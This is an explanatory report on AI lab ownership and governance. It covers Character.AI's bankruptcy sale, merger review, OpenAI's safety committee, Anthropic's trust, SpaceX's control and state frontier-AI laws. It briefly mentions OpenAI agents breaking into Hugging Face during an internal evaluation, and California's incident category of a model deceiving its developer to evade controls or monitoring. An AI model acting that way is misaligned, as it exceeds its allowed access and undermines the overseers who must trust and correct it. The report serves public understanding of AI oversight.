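### Character.AI, from Google's licence to bankruptcy

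Google made a similar deal in August 2024 with Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with some of their researchers. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026) gives Google's licence fee as $2.7 billion, much of which reportedly went to buy out earlier investors. In October 2024, Fortune reported that Character.AI had kept most of its staff but given up making its own AI models.

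Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI character. His mother sued Character.AI and Google that October. By then Character.AI's founders worked for Google, while Character.AI still ran the product. In May 2025 a judge allowed the claims against Google to go ahead. Both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others brought by families, so no court ruled on whether a company that licenses a lab's models and hires their makers can be liable for harm the lab's product did earlier.

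Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company told creditors that it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as US bankruptcy law permits. In such a sale, the buyer gets the assets, and people with claims against the old company must generally seek payment from the proceeds. Any part of Google's fee that had gone to shareholders in 2024 was no longer available to pay those claims.

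The most valuable and most sensitive asset in the Character.ai sale was the record of what users had told the chatbots. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling user data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page form contract for bidders, which offered the assets "as is".

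Character.AI then chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a one-day-old company, to open the bidding for the app and its user data at $10 million. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI tried to keep the backer's identity secret until the judge insisted on disclosure. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. By then 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

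Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won certain legal claims held by the company and a non-exclusive licence to some of its intellectual property for $20 million. Together the two bids came to about 2% of what Google had reportedly paid for its licence.

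The buyer is taking on the brand, website, apps and AI models, along with the accounts and chat histories of adult users. Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that accounts belonging to under-18s, and their data, will not transfer. That was a gain for the attorneys general, whether or not their objection led to it. It protects only the children whom the company can identify as under 18, so a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult may still have their conversations passed on.

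Character.AI also said the new owner was "committed to maintaining" its safety and privacy standards. Before the sale, these included a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, introduced in November 2025 after the lawsuits. A commitment in a press release is weak protection unless it is also in the contract or the court's order. Under the terms Character.AI requested, the buyer would be responsible for what the chatbots do from now on, but not for the harm that led to the earlier lawsuits. State and international investigations are continuing. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) noted that the sale still needed the judge's approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

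US bankruptcy law protects privacy promises more than safety promises. If a bankrupt company has told customers that it won't pass on their personal information, it can sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the promise or goes through a court review. An independent privacy ombudsman can advise the judge in that review. The law has no equivalent for a promise to test chatbots before release or to keep enough staff to notice when a user is in danger.

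### What merger authorities examine

The CMA concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger it could review. Microsoft had argued that it wasn't, because employees had resigned one by one to take new jobs, Inflection still owned Pi, and neither Pi's users nor their data had moved. UK law lets the CMA review a deal in which two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise means the activities of a business, or part of them, whatever the legal form. The CMA reasoned that the team is the core of an AI business, because its products soon go out of date without skilled people to develop them. In the CMA's view, Microsoft had gained a group with shared projects and working habits, which it couldn't have got by recruiting the same number of people separately.

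The CMA also had to show that the deal was large enough to review. Inflection's UK revenue was too low to qualify, so the CMA used a second test, which requires the merged businesses to supply at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had no more than 5% of UK visits to the chatbot websites in the CMA's data. The combined share was between 60% and 70% only because the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. A large company without a partnership like Microsoft's with OpenAI might have hired the same team and avoided a review.

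Investments can escape review in a different way. The law firm Weil explains that the CMA found Google had no material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy, in particular because their computing power and distribution agreements were not exclusive.

Once the CMA has the power to review a deal, it asks whether the deal could substantially lessen competition. Pi ranked tenth among the 14 chatbots in the data and wasn't gaining ground, and Microsoft had given Inflection little attention as a rival. The CMA therefore cleared the deal on 4 September 2024, more than five months after the announcement. A decision against the deal might have been easier to enforce earlier, since an authority can order a company to sell a factory but would struggle to send researchers back to a former employer.

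Safety can count in the test as an aspect of quality. The CMA may consider whether a merger would let a company lower quality as well as raise prices, and it lists safety among the features on which developers can compare models. Suppose parents prefer one companion chatbot because it responds well to children who mention self-harm, and its rivals improve their own products to keep up. If a rival then hired the chatbot's team and neglected this safety work, the CMA could treat the loss as harm to competition. It would need evidence that customers had noticed the difference and that no other company was likely to offer something as good.

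The CMA asked competitors whether emotional intelligence (the ability to respond to users' feelings) won customers, and concluded that it gave Inflection little advantage. The competition test gave the CMA no direct reason to ask whether a chatbot designed as a confidante was safe for vulnerable people, or who would run Inflection's safety reviews after the staff left.

The competition test fits severe risks even less well. A customer may switch chatbots after a bad answer, but few will switch because a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Most of the people at risk are not customers, so competition between products hardly reflects their safety. Competition may even make the problem worse if it pushes labs to release models before they finish testing. A merger that reduced this pressure could be good for safety and still fail the test.

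US law uses a similar standard. The Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and companies must notify the authorities before completing large ones. Hiring people or taking a non-exclusive licence does not normally trigger that duty, which helps to explain the form these deals take. The authorities can still investigate afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reportedly looked into the Inflection deal and Amazon's similar arrangement with Adept, another AI start-up, while the Justice Department examined Google's deal with Character.AI. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Bloomberg that the agency would look more closely at such deals because he was concerned that companies might be using them to avoid merger review. Closer scrutiny would make this form of deal less attractive, but it wouldn't require anyone to consider what happens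 to a lab's safety team.

### The terms on which Google bought DeepMind

Founders who want safety conditions therefore have to negotiate them. DeepMind's founders, including Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, tried this when Google bought their London lab in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Google agreed to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. The Economist reported in 2019 that a separate agreement would give the board control of DeepMind's most important technology if the lab created artificial general intelligence.

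On paper, this was an ambitious attempt to preserve stop authority after a change of control. Outsiders could not judge whether it worked, because Google never published the board's membership or any record of its decisions. The board may have influenced the company in private, but a board with undisclosed members would not meet Rosenbacke and colleagues' demand for a named person.

DeepMind's leaders evidently wanted stronger protection, since they spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give the lab more independence from Google. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Google had practical reasons to refuse, as it was paying for the lab's research and wanted to use the results in its products. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. In 2025 it dropped its 2018 company-wide pledge not to develop AI for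 weapons.

The founders had most of their bargaining power before they signed. Afterwards, Google owned DeepMind and so controlled both sides of any agreement between them. If Google had broken the terms, DeepMind could hardly have sued its own parent, and the founders could have done little more than complain or resign. An outside trustee with the right to go to court would have made the promise harder to abandon, if the trustee could also find out what Google was doing with the technology.

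## Boards, trusts and controlling owners

After DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, nobody outside Google could hold it to the terms of the sale. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to solve this problem by giving power over the company to people who don't run it. A nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's. At SpaceX, which owns the former xAI, Elon Musk can choose the whole board.

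In most companies, shareholders elect the board, so someone who buys most of the shares can choose the directors. All three companies have issued special shares that change this, so a buyer could own most of one of them and still have no say in choosing its directors.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most of the directors | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Musk |
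| Who chooses the rest | OpenAI Foundation | The seven co-founders | Musk |
| What directors weigh on safety | The mission alone | Shareholders' returns, the people affected and the public purpose | Ordinary directors' duties |
| Who above the chief executive can stop a release | The board; the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | The board | The board |

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which then controlled the business directly, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), and investors pressed the board to give way. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

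Accounts differ on how much Altman's dismissal had to do with safety. Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason, while an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. Either way, the directors had a clear legal right to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. Microsoft could have hired the staff without buying OpenAI, much as it did with Inflection four months later, leaving the board in charge of a company with hardly any employees.

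There are also objections to giving such a board more protection. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker whose owner, Unilever, could not easily remove its independent board. Seven US states sold almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings in a dispute over that board's decisions. Fried, a critic Fortune quotes, called the arrangement "ill-considered" because the board could do as it liked however much it cost Unilever. But a board meant to stop a profitable release must be able to cost the owners money.

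### What OpenAI promised California

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, spent months negotiating a different plan. That plan, completed on 28 October 2025, made the business a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

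The OpenAI foundation's power comes from its Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI agreed to in return for the state not objecting.

Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance its public purpose against shareholders' returns. On safety and security, Clause 8 requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director cannot vote to release a dangerous model in order to protect the share price, but she can if she thinks humanity is better off with OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. An outsider would struggle to prove that money was her real reason.

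Clause 9 keeps the SSC inside the nonprofit and gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to set out this right in a contract between the nonprofit and the company and send it to the attorney general.

Clause 10 requires the committee's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and is entitled to the information its directors regularly receive and any additional safety information they get. This gives him the same access to information as the directors, but it doesn't help him if management withholds a bad test result from them too.

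Under clause 11, the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI can revise those thresholds itself, but if it raised them to let a model through, the committee could still halt the release.

Clause 11 doesn't mention halting training or internal use. The approval right in clause 9 may cover both, since the committee oversees safety in "model development and deployment", but no clause explicitly grants a power to stop either. This gap matters because a power to halt releases would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which were taking part in an internal evaluation.

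Clause 7 requires the company to get the nonprofit's written approval before it sells itself or a material part of its assets, changes its mission, or creates most new kinds of shares with voting rights over directors. Clause 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. Under clause 20, a notice that omits material facts doesn't count as filed, and the attorney general can hire experts to examine the deal at the nonprofit's expense.

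Clause 24 of the memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither OpenAI nor the attorney general can end the agreement alone. This makes the promises much harder to drop than a safety framework. A tester who thinks the company has bypassed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can complain to the state, but she has no claim under the memorandum because she is not a party to it. The memorandum sets no fines, so a court would have to decide what to order.

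### Delaware's conditions

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely the same commitments, including the mission-only rule, the SSC's power to halt releases and advance notice of significant changes in governance. Delaware's role matters because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there and the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

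Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, can therefore act if California's loses interest. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes her as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". The group, which had campaigned against the original plan, judged the outcome a substantial improvement on it but a clear step down from the old structure, in which the nonprofit could manage the business as well as choose its directors.

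### Weak points in the agreement

When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's. If the company asks the nonprofit to approve a sale, nearly the same people make the request and decide on it. Not For Private Gain warned that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss them becomes "effectively meaningless". Clause 21 tries to address this through annual training on the directors' separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

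The overlap has some advantage, because directors who see the business from inside know more about it than a separate board that hears only what management chooses to report. But the foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's growth. Besides its 26% stake, it holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. From the company's 2025 value of about $500 billion, and with the same number of shares, a tenfold rise would make it worth $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the SSC towards speed. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, made a similar point to Stokel-Walker about directors who sit on both boards: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

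The nonprofit can also give up its control. Clause 2 lets its board decide whether to relinquish the Class N shares, and the nonprofit has the rights to appoint directors and approve a sale only while it holds those shares. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control and so require 21 days' notice, although clause 19 doesn't explicitly mention that case. The SSC's approval right comes from a separate contract and might survive, but the new owner would then control the company, which is the other party to that contract.

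Notice gives the attorney general time and information but no veto. During the 21 days, the office could negotiate, or ask a court to stop the nonprofit's directors from breaching their duty to the mission. If it did nothing, the sale could go ahead. A determined attorney general could probably make a bad deal very difficult, so the clause's value depends a lot on who holds the office.

OpenAI's ordinary shareholders also have some power to remove directors. Transformer describes the nonprofit as having the sole power to appoint and remove directors, but the memorandum uses "sole" only for appointments. Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI's corporate filings that two-thirds of the shareholders' votes can also remove a director. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board this way in any twelve months.

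If votes were proportional to the stakes of October 2025, the shareholders other than the foundation held 74% of them. They would have needed about nine-tenths of their votes to reach two-thirds of the total, which was impossible without Microsoft. The foundation would also have chosen the removed director's replacement. The threat of removal is therefore modest, but a director who had blocked a profitable model might still take it into account.

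Outsiders can't check the full extent of the SSC's powers. The nonprofit's board defined them in a resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI has not published, and clause 9 of the memorandum describes the approval right only as "consistent with current practice". The memorandum also sets no rule for who sits on the committee besides its chair, so members who are not independent of the company could outvote Kolter even if he is.

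### Did OpenAI meet the deadline for separate directors?

Delaware gave OpenAI until 28 October 2026 to have at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the company's board. OpenAI appears to have met this condition in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, and Stokel-Walker still described him in that role three weeks after the deadline.

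California's wording is slightly different. Clause 14 requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", besides the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano qualifies if "current" means a director at the time of the deadline, but not if it means someone who was already a director in October 2025. The first reading fits the clause's purpose better, since a newcomer can be at least as independent as an existing director. Neither attorney general appears to have publicly confirmed that OpenAI complied.

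Appointing Christiano also went further than the condition required. While at OpenAI, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, and he left in 2021 to found a research centre on AI alignment. On joining the board, he wrote that there was a substantial risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, that this could happen very soon, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. CNMO's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays these remarks and adds that he was to join the SSC.

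### Has the SSC ever stopped a release?

CNMO describes the SSC as having the final say over OpenAI's new models, including GPT-6 Astra. That is compatible with Altman's authority under the Preparedness Framework if the committee can refuse a release after he approves it. The committee's actions on Astra are not public. Kolter had not commented on that summer's security incidents by the time Christiano joined, and OpenAI did not answer questions about his position.

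Since then, OpenAI has withheld at least one model on safety grounds, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision may have come from the committee, from Altman or from the staff who ran the tests. OpenAI presented it as the company's own choice, as it did with the training pause of August 2026.

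It is unclear whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has ever ordered a halt. A lack of reported orders could mean that the committee approves everything, or that managers who expect a refusal fix models before submitting them. OpenAI could settle the matter without revealing technical secrets by publishing how many models the committee has reviewed, delayed and sent back.

Some staff treat the committee as a place to appeal. After OpenAI dismissed them in 2026, three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee and two other bodies because these bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". But the memorandum gives current employees no direct route to the committee.

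### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation before it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That form allows directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't stop shareholders from electing directors who care mainly about profit. Anthropic created the trust to address this problem, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect directors, and the number it could elect grew over time. Its five trustees are meant to balance the interests of the public and shareholders, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

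Four of the five trustee seats at Anthropic were filled in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors.

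The trust kept its powers when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the draft prospectus, gives the trust general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. Zinner reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that the final prospectus sets this majority at four of seven directors, with an extra approval requirement for one of the four seats. The trust has no vote on other shareholder business and no claim on profits.

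Anthropic's trust can't block a model's release directly. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If they thought a release was reckless, they could advise against it, or replace directors until the board was willing to stop it. Those directors would have to balance the company's public purpose against shareholders' returns, whereas OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider returns when making safety decisions.

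The trust had not been using all of its power to appoint directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong writer loops (2026) analysed the charter in force before the listing. One of the four board seats that the trust could fill had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie, so he would have won if the board had split along those lines over a model in early October. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat.

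Critics also doubt whether these are the right trustees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who also blogs as thezvi, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its members have run large institutions and advised governments, experience that is more useful for choosing directors than for judging whether a safety test was good enough. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped to choose the first trustees.

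### Who can overrule the trust

The listing gave Anthropic's seven co-founders, through a company they own, the single Class F share. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, enough to elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The public bought Class A shares, which together carry the other 49.9% however many Anthropic issues. Class F has no claim on profits, so the founders can sell or give away nearly all their other shares and still hold this majority.

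The founders' control is also limited. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, the Class F votes follow the Class A shareholders' votes. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust could outlast the founders' control.

Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, hold Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one. OpenAI also has Class N shares, but they carry the power to appoint its board. Google and several other suppliers can still influence Anthropic through contracts that set when it can draw on promised financing. Zinner notes that nobody has shown that a supplier used such a contract to pressure the company. But any director who votes to hold back a model will know that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, mostly for computing, falls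 due within a year.

The trust's powers are not permanent. In its original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. This rule was meant to protect investors from trustees who abused their position, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critical post, quotes a description of it as "a kind of failsafe". The post warns that outsiders did not know how large the majority had to be, and that if the threshold was low, the trust would exist only as long as investors liked its choices.

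loops found no such override in the charter that applied before the listing. Under that charter, turning the Class T share into an ordinary one needed the trust's own agreement as well as large majorities of several kinds of shareholder. loops inferred that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust after the listing if the employees join them. The employees would probably do this through Class E, another new class of shares, which goes to staff other than the founders and carries votes only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan as giving employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

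Requiring the employees' agreement protects the trust against founders who act alone. It offers less protection in a crisis, because employees could side with a popular chief executive, as they did when OpenAI's board was defeated in 2023. Anthropic's employees may well care more about safety than most, but many also own ordinary shares and would lose money if the trust blocked an important product.

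### Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX has two classes of shares. Class A, which the public can buy, has one vote per share, and Class B has ten. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the two classes vote together on most matters, but that Class B alone elects a majority of the board. Musk chooses those directors as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. He chooses the remaining directors as long as he also holds most of the combined votes of both classes.

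SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each, so they would have about 53% of the combined vote even if they made up only a tenth of all shares. If Musk sold enough shares to lose his majority of the combined vote, he could still choose most of the board through Class B. He is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, so he decides who sits on the board that is supposed to supervise him.

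This makes SpaceX a controlled company, which Nasdaq defines as one where a single person or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq normally requires most of a listed company's directors to be independent of management, and requires independent directors to set the chief executive's pay and oversee the choice of new directors. A controlled company can opt out of these rules, though it still needs an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts. SpaceX told investors that it intends to use such exemptions. Anthropic is a controlled company too, because of its founders' share, but the founders can't choose most of its board.

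The exemptions probably make little difference to safety at SpaceX. Musk would choose the directors even if most of them were independent, and he could replace any who opposed him. But the exemptions do remove a small source of resistance, since directors find it easier to ask awkward questions when they don't work for the company and management has no say in their pay.

The one advantage of concentrated control is that Musk could stop a model the same day if he became convinced it was dangerous, without persuading a committee or worrying that shareholders might remove him. The same control would also protect him if his decision were reckless.

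### An invented example: the owner wants to release and the safety staff object

Suppose each of the three companies has a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. The safety staff have found that users can bypass its safeguards in an afternoon. They want a month to repair them, but the person in charge wants to release the model on Friday.

At OpenAI, Altman can overrule his safety staff and the Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee can still block a release, even if the model is within every threshold, and so can the company's board. If Altman released the model anyway, the company would breach its contract with the nonprofit. The nonprofit could then dismiss the company's directors, and either attorney general could go to court. These checks depend on the committee hearing about a problem before release. The memorandum sets no deadline for sending it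 test results, so a manager who described a weakness as minor could release the model before anyone with the power to block it understood the problem.

Anthropic has no equivalent committee. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to release a model, and if both want to go ahead, staff who object have to persuade the board to stop the release. The four directors whom the trust elects could outvote the other three if all four seats are filled and they agree. If they hesitated, the trustees could replace them, but probably not before the release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management leave such a decision to the board, so the directors might not learn of the release until the company announces it.

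Nobody inside SpaceX can refuse Musk for long. Staff can argue with him or resign, and the directors could vote against him, but he could then replace them.

A buyer that wants the model released might first try to acquire OpenAI. The nonprofit can refuse to sell, or it can agree on the condition that the SSC keeps its approval right. The attorneys general can press for the same condition during the notice period. The committee's future is decided at this stage, because once the nonprofit has given up its Class N shares, the buyer can appoint directors who want to end the contract. A buyer that took only ordinary shares would own a large part of OpenAI but could not appoint any directors.

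A buyer could acquire every Class A share in Anthropic and still be outvoted by the founders, 50.1% to 49.9%, in every general vote. A merger would need approval from both the board, where the trust's directors have a majority, and the shareholders, where the founders have one, so either group can currently block it. The trust is at risk if the founders decide to sell and employees, whose shares would rise in value, help them overrule the trust before the merger vote.

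Nobody can buy control of SpaceX unless Musk sells it. If he did, the buyer of his Class B shares might get the same power over the board, or the extra votes might lapse on sale, as they do at many companies with two classes of shares. Either way, the buyer would not need the consent of a trust or nonprofit. An objection from the safety staff would have legal force only if a law or court gave it some.

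## Laws on frontier developers, compared with licensing in nuclear power and banking

American law does not yet give a safety team's objection that kind of force. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, and all three laws mainly require a company to write, publish and follow its own safety rules. A new owner can't cancel these duties as it could cancel a voluntary promise. But state officials don't have to approve a new owner or a new head of safety, whereas regulators in some other dangerous or fragile industries do.

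### Whom California's law covers

California's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026, while the other two laws start in 2027. It covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

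The revenue of affiliates counts too. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controller, so a takeover can change a lab's duties. Suppose a lab with $40 million in revenue has trained a model above the computing threshold. On its own, it has to publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company with $10 billion in revenue buys it in March, the lab becomes a large developer and must also publish a safety framework. The act doesn't specify whether the two companies must already have been affiliates in the previous year, so the lab might argue that the heavier duties start only in January. A lab could lose those duties if a large company spins it off.

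SpaceX's purchase of xAI probably made no difference on this point, because Elon Musk already controlled both companies, which would have made them affiliates before the merger. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors, but an investor without voting rights might not count.

### What a large developer must do, and by when

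A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, security, outside assessment and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

The bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A new owner can therefore lawfully lower a lab's standards. xAI was free to delete its numerical limits in June 2026, as long as it gave its reasons for any material change on time.

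With 30 days to publish its reasons, a new owner could also weaken the framework on Monday, release a model on Friday and explain the change almost four weeks later. The act doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime. The owner would still have to publish a transparency report by the day of release, summarising the risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. That report could not contain a materially false statement unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

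Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. This duty continues when the head of safety leaves, so the state still receives the summaries even if the successor is inexperienced.

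A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result
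- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The definition of a catastrophic risk covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, nobody was reported hurt and no damage on that scale came to light. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the break-in only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the last item describes.

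California's *SB 53* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for large developers that miss a required publication or report, make a prohibited false statement, or fail to follow their own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the law gives no official the power to halt a release. The maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group. For SpaceX, it is less than a millionth of the value Musk put on the merged company.

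California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 as of early December 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. The number of incidents companies have reported is unknown because the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

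### Does a buyer inherit the duties?

SB 53 has no clause on successors or changes of control. Its duties attach to whoever trained the model, so who holds them after an acquisition depends on the form of the deal.

If a buyer acquires a lab's shares, the lab is still the company that trained the model, so it keeps its duties and its liability for past violations. The buyer controls how the lab meets those duties. In a merger, ordinary company law normally passes the lab's obligations to the surviving company.

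On a literal reading, a company that buys only a model's weights in an asset sale isn't a frontier developer, because it hasn't trained anything. It probably becomes one if it fine-tunes the model, since the act counts the computing power used in the original training as well as in later modifications. But a buyer that sold access to the unchanged model could argue that it doesn't need a framework or have to report incidents. A court might well reject this argument, because the California Legislature instructed judges to read the act liberally in favour of its purposes. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

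In a licence-and-hire deal, the duties stay with the lab that trained the model, even if it no longer has the staff to carry them out. The larger company owes duties for the models it trains itself. If the lab has modest revenue and no large affiliate, it doesn't need a framework.

SB 53 doesn't require a lab to have a safety leader, so replacing one creates no duty under the law. However, a lab can give the post legal weight by writing it into its safety framework. Anthropic's framework gives its Responsible Scaling Officer a joint say in releases. If Anthropic left that post empty and released a model anyway, California could argue that the company had broken its own framework. Anthropic could avoid this by first rewriting the policy and then publishing its reasons.

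### New York and Illinois require notice of a new owner

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, on 27 March 2026. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that late amendments brought the law much closer to California's SB 53. The two laws have the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same 30-day rule for framework changes.

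New York's incident deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can start when a developer learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, while California's period starts on discovery. The difference would matter if an incident like the Hugging Face break-in were reportable. New York could ask whether OpenAI already had enough facts from the June alert, weeks before the company understood what had happened. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

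New York also requires large developers to register, under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. After notice and a hearing, the state can charge the company $1,000 for each day its statement is missing or false.

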